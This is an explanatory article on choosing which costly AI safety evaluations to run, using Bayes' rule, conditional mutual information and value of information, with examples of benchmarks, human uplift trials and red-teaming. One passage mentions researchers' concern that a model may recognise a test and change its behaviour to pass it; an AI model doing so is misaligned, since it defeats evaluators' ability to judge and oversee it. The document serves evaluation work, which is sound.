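# Choosing which expensive AI safety evaluations to run, given earlier results: the value of information

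## The decision: whether to pay for another safety test

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests before a model is released. Many look for dangerous capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or at guiding a beginner through work with viruses. A quick test, usually automated, gives the model tasks and scores its answers within hours or days. A deep test, such as a trial with human volunteers, can take months and cost far more. It therefore makes sense to run the quick tests first and then decide whether a deep test is still worth running. That depends partly on how much the deep test would add to the quick tests' results, which information theory measures as conditional mutual information. It also depends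 on how much the added information would improve the decision about release, which decision theory measures as the value of information.

Companies already face roughly this choice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, and described a growing suite of automated evaluations alongside expert-led "deep dives". A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend deployment or ask for stronger protections or further evaluation. Further evaluation costs money and takes up time before the release, and the time is often scarcer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It had to cut the scope of its assessment. Under the voluntary standard that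 SecureBio follows, an assessment often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, from April 2 to April 9, 2026.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses the figure of 20 business days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the one week that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. It argues that with three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only the obvious problems, and usually have no time to design new methods or repeat failed runs. Anyone who wants a deep test before release therefore has to ask for it early or persuade the developer to wait.

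### What the tests are and what they cost

The standard quick test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In an agent benchmark, the model also gets tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many steps on its own. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each.

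Costs vary widely around that average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single run of one agent through GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search and reasoning, cost anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829. Spending more did not reliably produce a better score. One agent at about the top price got 28.5% of the tasks right, while another got 57.6% for $1,686. A single run is also weak evidence, since performance on one customer-service benchmark can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed consistently over eight. Hugging Face calculates that running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000.

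None of those nine benchmarks tests for a dangerous capability, so they show only what the method costs. A closer comparison is *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security flaws in software. Its budget for running nine models once through 353 tasks, under two agent set-ups, was about $5,000 including contingency. Generating the tasks cost a few hundred dollars more.

Harder tasks are more expensive to test because the model needs more tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, and developers charge by the token. Some frontier evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, according to *Optimal stopping*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A smaller token budget saves money, but a low score may then only mean that the model ran out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models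 budgets far above the usual ones, up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a 32-step exercise on a mock computer network. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, in mathematics and on several other benchmarks. Newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate their abilities by a growing margin.

Among deep tests, the human trial, which researchers call an uplift study, has the clearest price. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes the usual design, in which one group works with AI tools and a control group works without them, though generally with basic internet access. The tasks can include physical lab work, as in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), where Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never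 worked in a wet lab had to put a piece of DNA into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to produce a peptide.

A larger trial in the summer of 2025 cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of the 153 novices recruited for eight weeks of laboratory tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published the lessons of a researcher who helped to run the trial with Active Site. A team of four worked on the project for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to such a trial is fairly cheap, but recruiting teams of experts instead of novices would be harder.

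Expert red-teaming is another kind of deep test, in which specialists try to draw the harmful behaviour out of the model themselves. Their success depends partly on their access to the model. With what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals and lets the evaluator train it further on their own data. White-box access covers all the internals, including the activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer). Some attacks on the internals have uncovered capabilities that input-output testing missed. Deeper access also increases the risk that a developer's secrets leak, and guarding against that takes staff time.

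Audits can cover the company as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for third-party assessment of developers' safety and security practices. The US Chamber of Commerce, in a comment cited by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, estimated that AI audits in general cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another commenter called the costs modest compared with those of development. Both estimates are vague, and neither is specific to a white-box audit of a frontier model.

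Deep evaluations therefore cost much more than quick ones, but the size of the gap depends on which costs are counted. A benchmark is cheap to run but can be expensive to build. METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, the same range as the human trial, and adds that models tend to outgrow a benchmark within months. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. But an evaluator with a finished benchmark and a model due out soon has already spent the money to build it, so the cost that matters is the price of the next test.

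### From a test result to a probability

An evaluator wants to establish whether the model has the dangerous capability. This is the target, Y, which equals 1 if the model has the capability and 0 if it does not. Below, "dangerous" means Y=1 and "safe" means Y=0.

The prior is the probability the evaluator assigns to Y=1 before any test, perhaps based on earlier models of similar size. In the example used from here on, the prior is 20%. A test result raises or lowers this probability, and the updated probability is the posterior.

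How far it moves depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous models that test positive, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of safe models that test positive. Quick test A has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, so it misses one dangerous model in ten and raises a false alarm on three safe models in ten.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. The token budgets that McFadyen and colleagues studied are one source of misses. Benchmark scores can cause false alarms. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet the trial that METR describes found no significant effect of AI help on novices' success across its core laboratory tasks. A high benchmark score therefore looks like weak evidence that a model can enable a novice to do that work.

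The effect of A is easiest to see with a thousand imaginary models, of which 200 are dangerous:

| | A positive | A negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (Y=1) | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe (Y=0) | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Test A is positive for 420 of the 1,000 models, so the probability of a positive result is 0.42. Of those 420 models, 180 are dangerous, so the posterior probability that a model is dangerous after a positive result is 180/420, or 42.9%. The other 580 models test negative, a probability of 0.58, and 20 of them are dangerous, so the posterior after a negative result is 20/580, or 3.4%.

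Bayes' rule is the same division in general form. For a positive result:

posterior = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

= (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 = 0.429

For a negative result, each rate gives way to its complement, the share of models on which the test comes out negative:

posterior = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.58 = 0.034

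When safe models outnumber dangerous ones four to one, a model that tests positive has about a 43% chance of being dangerous, even though the test has 90% sensitivity. Out of 100 models, the test would flag about 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and, because its false positive rate is 30%, about 24 of the 80 safe ones.

The posterior is a probability of danger. Uncertainty needs a separate measure, because an evaluator who puts the probability at 3% and one who puts it at 97% are equally sure of themselves. That measure is entropy. For a target with two possible values and a probability p of Y=1, it is

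H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss, with p at one half, has an entropy of exactly one bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can have. A certainty has none.

At the prior of 20%, the entropy is 0.72 bits. A negative result from A lowers it to 0.22, and a positive result raises it to 0.99, almost the entropy of a fair coin toss. It rises because the evaluator began fairly confident that the model was safe, and after the positive result considers safe and unsafe about equally likely. A test lowers entropy on average over its possible results, but a particular result can leave the evaluator less sure than before.

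### The deep test and the stakes

Deep test B has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It raises far fewer false alarms than A, but it misses two in ten dangerous models, while A misses one in ten. An expensive test could well miss more if it is a human trial, because the results depend on what participants get out of the model as well as what the model can do. In the 2025 trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failing experiment might have helped the model diagnose it.

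We assume the two tests are independent given Y. If A misses a dangerous model, B is no more likely to miss it, and if A raises a false alarm on a safe model, B is no more likely to raise one too. This assumption keeps the arithmetic simple, but it may well fail for real tests. Researchers quoted by NPR worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it, and such a model could pass both tests for the same reason.

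The decision-maker has two actions to choose from. The losses, in arbitrary units, are these:

| | Model dangerous (Y=1) | Model safe (Y=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Release with standard safeguards | 100 | 0 |
| Release with extra safeguards | 10 | 10 |

Extra safeguards lead to a loss of 10 whether or not the model is dangerous, because they take engineering work and turn away some legitimate users. Standard safeguards lead to a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous (Y=1) and no loss otherwise, so their expected loss is 100 times the probability that Y=1. The two expected losses are equal when that probability is 10%, which is the decision threshold p*. Above p*, extra safeguards are the better choice. The prior is 20%, so they are the better choice even without a test.

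In the same units, A costs 0.1 and B costs 1, including the cost of delay. If one unit were $1.9 million, the cost of the human trial, extra safeguards would cost $19 million and releasing a dangerous model with standard safeguards would cost $190 million. A biological catastrophe could cost vastly more, and a larger loss would lower the threshold. The example also assumes the decision is final, but METR points out that a developer who keeps a model's weights private can still tighten its safeguards after release if a later trial turns out badly.

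Suppose test A's result is in. If it was positive, the probability of danger is 42.9% and the evaluator is about as uncertain as possible, so paying for a better test seems natural. If it was negative, the probability is 3.4% and the matter seems nearly settled, but 20 of every 580 such models are dangerous and would be released with standard safeguards, at a loss of 100 each. Test B costs 1 in either case. Which result, if either, justifies paying for it?

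## Conditional mutual information: what a new test adds to the old ones

Information theory measures learning as a fall in entropy, so the first step in judging test B is to see how much entropy A leaves. The entropy of Y starts at 0.722 bits and becomes 0.985 after a positive result from A or 0.216 after a negative one. The average of these two figures, weighted by how often each result occurs, is the uncertainty about Y that remains after test A, written H(Y|A):

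H(Y|A) = 0.42 × 0.985 + 0.58 × 0.216 = 0.539 bits

Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before the test and the average uncertainty after it:

I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) = 0.722 − 0.539 = 0.183 bits

The same calculation for B alone gives I(Y;B) = 0.275 bits. B is more informative than A even though it misses twice as many dangerous models, because it raises a third as many false alarms and most models are safe.

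An evaluator who already has A's result can't expect to gain the full 0.275 bits from B, since A has already supplied some of that information. The quantity that allows for this is conditional mutual information, or CMI:

I(Y;B|A) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|A,B)

Here H(Y|A,B) is the average uncertainty left after both tests. Calculating it means sorting the thousand imaginary models by both results, using the assumption that the two tests' errors are unrelated:

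| Results | Models | Of these, dangerous | Posterior | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive, B positive | 168 | 144 | 85.7% | 0.592 |
| A positive, B negative | 252 | 36 | 14.3% | 0.592 |
| A negative, B positive | 72 | 16 | 22.2% | 0.764 |
| A negative, B negative | 508 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.066 |

Weighting each entropy by its share of the models gives H(Y|A,B) = 0.337 bits. The CMI is therefore 0.539 − 0.337 = 0.202 bits, about three quarters of the information B gives alone.

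*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on how learning programs should gather information, defines CMI first for a single earlier result and then as an average over all the results that could have occurred. The 0.202 bits figure is an average over positive and negative results of A, which give different values.

### The chain rule and the overlap

The information in a pair of tests is the information in one of them plus what the other adds to it. This is the chain rule:

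I(Y;A,B) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;B|A) = 0.183 + 0.202 = 0.385 bits

The total doesn't depend on the order of the tests. If B came first, it would supply 0.275 bits and A would add 0.109, which gives the same 0.385 apart from rounding. With more tests, each new one counts only for the information it adds to all the earlier ones.

The rule's sum is the information from both tests together, but it is easy to mistake it for the information from the new test alone. *Is my model's score portable to a different target?* (2026), a statistical analysis of loan data, warns against this mistake. In the running example, A and B together give 0.183 + 0.202 = 0.385 bits, while B alone gives 0.275.

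Test B gives 0.275 bits alone and 0.202 bits once A's result is known, so the two tests overlap by 0.073 bits. Together they give 0.385 bits, less than the 0.458 an evaluator would expect from adding the standalone figures.

B removes 38% of the uncertainty about Y when it is run first, and 37% of what is left when it is run after A, so the overlap doesn't necessarily mean that B works less well as a second test. B adds fewer bits after A mainly because there is less uncertainty left to remove. Nearly half of the original uncertainty remains after both tests.

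### Why CMI is never negative, and when it is zero

Although a positive result from A raises the uncertainty about Y, the average uncertainty over both results can't be higher than it was before the test. The prior of 20% is the average of the two posteriors, 42.9% and 3.4%, weighted by how often each occurs. The entropy curve peaks in the middle and bends downwards on both sides, so the weighted average entropy of two different points on it is always lower than the entropy at their weighted average. The same argument applies to B within each of A's results, so CMI can't be negative.

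The formal proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, define CMI directly in terms of this divergence. In the running example, their definition compares the joint probabilities of Y and B, given A's result, with the probabilities they would have if Y and B were unrelated given that result. It then averages the divergence over A's possible results. The divergence is never negative (Gibbs' inequality), and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

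CMI is zero exactly when B and Y are independent given A. A then "screens off" B from Y, meaning that someone who knows A's result would not change their probability of danger after seeing any result from B. This happens if A's result already determines Y, if B is pure noise, or if B is a copy of A, with or without random errors added.

Reprocessing old results is a common way to produce such a copy. The data-processing inequality, which Lu and colleagues also set out, implies that nobody can extract more information about Y from a set of results than the results contain. A new grader applied to A's transcripts therefore adds nothing to the full transcripts. It can still add something to the verdict "negative", because a verdict discards most of what the transcripts show. In the loan analysis, *Is my model's score portable to a different target?* gives the example of two borrowers who both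 avoided late fees, although a model had given one a risk score of 0.49 and the other 0.01. Their fee records are the same, but the scores may still help predict who will default. Two AI models that both test negative can differ in the same way, with one scoring just under the pass mark and the other near zero. Before an evaluator pays for B, it makes sense to condition on A's full score, which costs nothing extra and may leave B with less to add.

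### Correlation between tests

People often judge whether a new test is redundant by how strongly its results correlate with those of an old one. This correlation is easy to calculate and doesn't require knowing which models are really dangerous. But because it leaves out the target, it doesn't measure what the new test adds to our knowledge of the target, as CMI does.

A new test can add information even when its results correlate strongly with those of an earlier test. Suppose that half of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a quick test gets 50 of them wrong, 25 dangerous and 25 safe, while a deep test gets all of them right. The tests agree on 950 models and their correlation is 0.9, but the deep test still removes all the uncertainty left after the quick test, 0.29 bits. In the running example, the correlation between A and B is only 0.32, yet B adds less, 0.20 bits.

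Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, make the same point about choosing inputs for a statistical model. They construct two variables that correlate strongly within each class, yet together separate the classes almost perfectly, which neither does alone. The second variable adds nothing only when the correlation is perfect. They also show that variables that look redundant can help by averaging out noise. Two measurements of the same thing with independent errors separate two classes √2 times better than one. Repeating a noisy agent benchmark is useful for the same reason.

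An identity shows what correlation leaves out:

overlap = I(Y;B) − I(Y;B|A) = I(A;B) − I(A;B|Y)

I(A;B) is the mutual information between the two tests' results, which measures how closely they are related. I(A;B|Y) measures the relationship that remains among models that are all dangerous, or all safe, and so whether the tests' errors are related. In the running example the errors are unrelated, so I(A;B|Y) is zero and the overlap of 0.073 bits equals I(A;B). When errors are related, an evaluator who looks only at how often the tests agree can badly misjudge the overlap.

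### A test's accuracy on its own

A test's own accuracy is no better as a guide, and it can mislead even when there is only one test. Test A classifies 740 of the 1,000 models correctly, while calling every model safe would classify 800 correctly. But Test A provides 0.183 bits of information, and calling every model safe provides none.

The AUC ("area under the curve") is a better measure of standalone performance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Test A has an AUC of 0.80 and test B has an AUC of 0.85. But the AUC also doesn't take any earlier test into account.

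A simulation in *Conditional mutual information is just log-loss gain* (2026) shows how far choosing tests by AUC can mislead. It uses two numerical predictors of a yes-or-no outcome, which becomes more likely as either rises. The correlation between them can range from zero to nearly one. When they are unrelated, the second predictor has an AUC of about 0.71 and adds 0.084 nats to the first. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.084 nats is 0.12 bits.) As the correlation rises to 0.95, the second predictor's AUC climbs to about 0.85 because it takes on more of the first one's predictive power. Its CMI falls towards zero, which it reaches when the second predictor is an exact copy of the first. Someone who chose tests by AUC would prefer the near-copy to the independent predictor, although the near-copy adds almost nothing.

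The example is artificial, and its bell-shaped scores are smoother than real test results. It proves only that AUC and CMI can move in opposite directions, but that is enough to rule out substituting AUC for CMI.

The running example can show the same thing with accuracy held constant. Keep A's and B's sensitivities and false-positive rates as they are, and change only which models they get wrong:

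| How the errors fall | Models on which A and B disagree | What B adds after A |
|---|---|---|
| They coincide as far as possible | 180 of 1,000 | 0.103 bits |
| They are unrelated (the running example) | 324 of 1,000 | 0.202 bits |
| They never coincide | 380 of 1,000 | 0.301 bits |

B contributes three times as much in the bottom row as in the top row, and a report on B alone could not show this difference. In the bottom row, every model that tests positive on both tests is dangerous, and every model that tests negative on both is safe.

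Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, prove a general result of this kind for two experts who each give one of two opinions about a yes-or-no question. For any pair of experts with unrelated errors, there is a more informative pair with the same individual accuracies that disagrees more often. "More informative" means that no decision-maker would do worse with that pair, whatever the stakes, and at least one would do better. They add that such a pair may not be available, and an evaluator likewise has to choose among the safety tests that exist. Still, the result is a reason to prefer a deep test that fails for different reasons from the quick one, even over a slightly more accurate test that fails for the same reasons.

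The best single test doesn't always belong to the best pair, even when the tests' errors are unrelated. *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (Cover, 1974) describes two experiments, the first of which has a lower probability of error when each is run once. With two observations, running the second experiment twice gives the fewest errors, followed by running each once, then running the first twice. Cover measures classification errors rather than bits of information, but ranking tests one at a time can pick the wrong pair under either measure.

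### Redundancy and synergy

Two tests are redundant to the extent that they give the same information about the target. They are synergistic to the extent that they give more together than the sum of what each gives alone. The extreme case of synergy is the exclusive-or. Suppose that A and B each come out positive half the time, that all four combinations are equally likely, and that a model is dangerous exactly when the two results differ:

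| A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Safe |
| Negative | Positive | Dangerous |
| Positive | Negative | Dangerous |
| Positive | Positive | Safe |

Suppose half of the models that test positive on A are dangerous, and so are half of those that test negative. A alone then gives zero bits about Y (whether a model is dangerous). Suppose B alone also gives zero bits, but the two results together determine Y. The conditional mutual information between B and Y given A is then one bit. An evaluator who screened tests one at a time would discard both.

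A milder version of this pattern is plausible in real safety tests, though an exact match is unlikely. In an example with invented numbers, 20% of models are dangerous, and half of all runs of a capability benchmark fail for technical reasons unrelated to danger, such as a token budget that is too small. Dangerous models score high when the run is sound, and every other run produces a low score. The second test is an expert review of the transcripts, which establishes only whether the run was sound. By itself, the review gives no information about danger, because 20% of models are dangerous whether or not their run was sound. After a low score, however, it is very useful. A low score leaves an 11% probability of danger, which the review lowers to zero if the run was sound or raises to 20% if it failed. Averaged over all scores, the review adds 0.092 bits of information about danger.

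This kind of synergy requires the two tests' errors to be related. If the errors are unrelated given Y, the identity above makes the overlap equal to I(A;B), which can't be negative, so B never adds more after A than it would alone. Errors that never coincide are related, and in the bottom row of the earlier table, which shows this case, B adds 0.301 bits after A and 0.275 alone.

However, Williams and Beer (2010) show in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* that the overlap is a net figure, redundancy minus synergy, and can therefore hide both. In one of their examples, two sources share half a bit of redundant information and provide another half bit only in combination, so the net figure is zero. With three sources, the net figure is nearly meaningless, because it is the same whether all three are perfect copies of the target or they reveal something about it only when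 all three are combined.

Williams and Beer divide the information in two sources into four parts: what is unique to each source, what is redundant, and what is synergistic. They define redundancy as the smaller of the amounts that the two sources provide about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. In the running example, A provides less information than B about both dangerous and safe models, so all of A's 0.183 bits count as redundant. Another 0.093 bits are unique to B, and the remaining 0.109 bits count as synergy. This is an odd result, since the tests' errors are unrelated. It arises because the definition depends only on how much information each test provides, and not on whether the tests provide the same information.

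*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) also finds the definition unsatisfactory and proposes a different one. It notes that there is no agreement on how best to measure redundancy and synergy. The number of parts is also a problem. Williams and Beer calculate that there would be more than 5 × 10²² parts for a target and eight sources.

An evaluator choosing the next test doesn't need this division. CMI is the sum of the information unique to B (here 0.093 bits) and the information B provides only in combination with A (0.109 bits), and running B gives the evaluator both. The total of 0.202 bits is the same under any definition of redundancy.

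### The target and the population

How much information a test provides depends on what the evaluator wants to know and which models they average over.

Evaluators first have to choose the target, Y. A week of expert red-teaming teaches them a great deal about a model, but I(Y;B|A) measures only what bears on Y. Lu and colleagues face the same problem with learning programs, whose surroundings contain far more than the programs could ever learn. They have the designer choose a "learning target" and count only information about that target.

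The figure can change considerably with the target. In *Is my model’s score portable to a different target?*, a score trained to predict whether a borrower would incur a late fee has nearly the same AUC for late fees (0.653) as for whether the loan would end in a loss (0.648). Yet it carries more than three times as much information about losses (0.0188 nats) as about late fees (0.0054 nats). Much of the gap comes from the base rates. Only 4% of the loans incurred a late fee, while 16% ended in a loss, so there was more uncertainty about losses to remove. The score removes about 3% of the uncertainty about late fees and 4% of the uncertainty about losses.

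Whether a human trial looks worthwhile can depend on the choice of target, Y. If Y is whether a model can answer virologists' troubleshooting questions, a question benchmark removes nearly all the uncertainty and a laboratory trial can add little. If Y is whether the model enables novices to do the laboratory work, much of the uncertainty remains after the benchmark, and the trial could remove a good part of it. Evaluators who disagree about a trial's CMI may be disagreeing about what Y should be, so they should agree on Y first.

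How much B adds depends just as much on the population of models. The 0.202 bits are an average over models of which 20% are dangerous. If only 2% are dangerous, perhaps because the models are older and smaller, B adds only 0.036 bits after A, assuming both tests keep the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. If none are dangerous, neither B nor a perfect test would add any information, because there is no uncertainty to remove.

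A deep test can therefore look useless across past models and still be valuable for the next one. Suppose a developer ran B on ten earlier models, all of them harmless, and B never changed the conclusion drawn from A. An excellent test would be just as likely to produce this record as a worthless one. A developer who dropped B for this reason would do so just as models were becoming capable enough for it to matter.

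The relationship between the tests can change too. Among past models, A and B may have agreed because both followed general ability, which made B redundant. They could disagree on a new model with specialised training in biology. B can also have a low average value but matter a great deal for a small group of models. If it adds nothing for 95% of models and 0.6 bits for an identifiable 5%, its average is 0.03 bits, which would be a poor reason to skip it for a model in the 5%.

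An evaluator who wants the CMI for a new model should therefore start from the probability that this model is dangerous, not the share of past models that were. Past results are still useful for estimating the tests' error rates, but they must include dangerous models to show how often a test misses one. Results from ten harmless models, for example, help estimate only how often B raises a false alarm.

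## Value of information: whether a result could change the decision

Test B adds 0.202 bits of information after test A, and running it incurs 1 unit of loss. An evaluator can't compare these figures directly, because bits depend only on probabilities, not on the loss from a wrong decision. The value of information measures a test's benefit in units of loss too. It is the expected loss of deciding now minus the expected loss of deciding after seeing the result.

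Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He argued that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, because that also depends on the consequences. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its competitors' lowest bid. Learning that bid would be worth 27 times as much to the company as learning its own costs.

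The method of calculation comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They separate choosing an action once a result is in ("terminal analysis") from choosing the experiment ("preposterior analysis"). In preposterior analysis, before anyone pays for the experiment, the analyst lists its possible results, finds the best action after each one, and averages the expected losses, weighted by how likely each result is.

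### What the tests in the example are worth

The calculation is easiest with what Raiffa and Schlaifer call opportunity loss, which is the loss from an action minus the loss from the action that would have been best had the truth been known. For a dangerous model the best action is extra safeguards, at a loss of 10, so standard safeguards lose 90 more than necessary. For a safe model the best action is standard safeguards, so extra safeguards lose 10 more than necessary:

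| Opportunity loss | Model dangerous (Y=1) | Model safe (Y=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Release with standard safeguards | 90 | 0 |
| Release with extra safeguards | 0 | 10 |

A miss therefore costs 90 and a false alarm costs 10. The 10% threshold follows from these two costs, because it is the probability p at which 90p equals 10(1 − p):

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%

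Without any test, the probability of danger is 20% and the developer uses extra safeguards. These are unnecessary for the 80% of models that are safe, so the expected opportunity loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A perfect test would remove all of this loss, so no test can be worth more than 8. The developer can therefore turn down any test that costs more than 8 units, or about $15 million at $1.9 million a unit, without looking at its error rates.

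An imperfect test removes only part of the expected loss of 8 per model. Suppose the developer uses test A alone, with extra safeguards after a positive result and standard safeguards after a negative one. Among 1,000 models, A misses 20 dangerous ones, at a loss of 90 each, and raises 240 false alarms, at a loss of 10 each. The total loss is 4,200, or 4.2 per model, so A is worth 8 − 4.2 = 3.8 per model. Test B alone misses 40 dangerous models and raises 80 false alarms, for a loss of 4.4 per model, so B is worth 3.6.

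If the developer already has A's result, B is worth much less. After a positive A, the probability of danger is 85.7% if B is also positive and 14.3% if B is negative. Both are above 10%, so the developer uses extra safeguards either way. After a negative A, a positive B raises the probability from 3.4% to 22.2%, and the developer switches from standard to extra safeguards. This happens for 72 of the 1,000 models. The switch saves 90 on each of the 16 dangerous models and wastes 10 on each of the 56 safe ones, for a net saving of 1,440 − 560 = 880, or 0.88 per model across all 1,000.

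On average, then, B is worth 0.88 after A and costs 1. A developer who committed to running B on every model, whatever A showed, would lose 0.12 per model. (All of B's value comes from the models that test negative on A, where it is worth 1.52.)

Once A's result is known, the value of B drops by three quarters, from 3.6 to 0.88, while the information it provides drops by only about a quarter, from 0.275 bits to 0.202. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this remaining value the marginal value of a signal. They prove that the ratio of marginal value to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards, so B's standalone value is a poor guide to its value as a second test.

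Subtracting a test's cost from its value makes sense only if both are in the same unit. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's example, a clinic director testing a new drug measures both the benefit of the right choice and the cost of the trial in patients cured. The subtraction also assumes that a loss of 100 is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10, which may not be true for an organisation that a large enough loss could ruin.

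Such an organisation must also take care in how it compares tests. *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (Gruet, 2026) reports a result by the decision analysts Ali Abbas and Gordon Hazen that the two standard ways to value information agree only if the decision-maker is risk-neutral. One measures the rise in expected utility, and the other measures the most the decision-maker would pay for the information. Abbas recommends asking every team in an organisation what it would pay, using the same attitude to risk throughout, so that headquarters can compare the answers. A developer whose biology and cybersecurity teams both want a deep test could do the same.

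### When a result can change what somebody does

The reasoning behind these numbers applies to any test:

1. A test result affects the loss only through what somebody does after seeing it.
2. If the same action is best after every possible result, it is also the best action without the test.
3. The expected loss is then the same with the test as without it, and the test has no decision value, however much it teaches.
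4. If some possible result makes a different action better, switching after that result lowers the expected loss. After any other result the decision-maker can carry on as before, so nothing is lost.
5. The loss falls only if the decision-maker really does switch.

A test has decision value only if some possible result would justify a different action and somebody will act on that result. Evaluators can easily forget the second condition because it doesn't depend on the test's quality. B is worth nothing to a developer whose launch date and safeguards are already fixed, even if a positive result would make extra safeguards the better choice. If the developer might ignore the result, B's value falls in proportion to that chance. Even after a negative result on A, B is worth its cost only if the chance that somebody acts on its result is at least about two in three.

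Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who build safety evaluations at Pattern Labs, recommend in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that evaluators work out whether a result could change a decision before they design the test. They suggest naming the decision, then asking whether the results will be its only basis and whether experts will interpret them or a system will turn them into an automatic verdict. In their example, an official wants to know whether a model would help software developers attack the infrastructure they work on. If the official's state has no nuclear plants, the evaluation doesn't need a nuclear scenario.

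They also want the evaluators to agree in advance on the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, because a dispute about it does more harm during the final assessment than at the design stage. This level defines Y. An organisation has to settle the decision threshold p* separately, because otherwise it wouldn't know what to do with a 14% probability that the model has reached that level.

The first step of the argument can fail, because a test may do some good whatever its result. Developers may take more care if they expect outsiders to examine their model, and an evaluator who builds a new method can reuse it. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2027), which presents a theory of how programs should spend effort before they return an answer, leaves out steps that change the world directly. An evaluator has to include these direct effects, but can count them as separate benefits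 that have little to do with how many bits the test yields.

The fourth step assumes that the decision-maker interprets the result correctly. Amin and colleagues show that an informative recommendation from an AI system can worsen the decisions of people who treat it as independent of what they already know, when both rest partly on the same evidence.

The same mistake is possible with safety tests. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model with standard safeguards loses 500 instead of 100, which lowers the threshold for extra safeguards to 2%, and that B always comes out negative when A does, because the same flaw affects both. After two negative results the probability of danger is still 3.4%, so the developer should use extra safeguards. If the developer believes the tests' errors are unrelated, they will calculate 0.8% and choose standard safeguards, for an expected loss of 17 instead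 of the 10 they would have lost if they had run only A.

### Why bits and value come apart

B gives more information than A (0.275 bits against 0.183), but A has the higher value (3.8 against 3.6). Bits don't measure how bad an error is, and here the loss from a miss is nine times the loss from a false alarm. Per 1,000 models, B raises 160 fewer false alarms than A, which reduces the loss by 1,600, but it also has 20 more misses, which add 1,800.

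Bits do measure value for one kind of decision-maker, a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster must state a probability that the model is dangerous and is penalized by −log₂ of the probability they gave to the true outcome. Before any test, their best forecast is 20%, and their expected penalty is 0.722 bits, the entropy of Y. Seeing A's result lowers the expected penalty to 0.539 bits, so A is worth 0.183 bits to them, exactly its mutual information. Tuisov derives this equivalence for what statisticians call log loss, as do Amin and colleagues. By the same argument, B is worth its CMI, 0.202 bits, to a forecaster who already has A's result. But a forecaster benefits from any result that improves the stated probability, while a developer benefits only if the result moves the probability across 10%.

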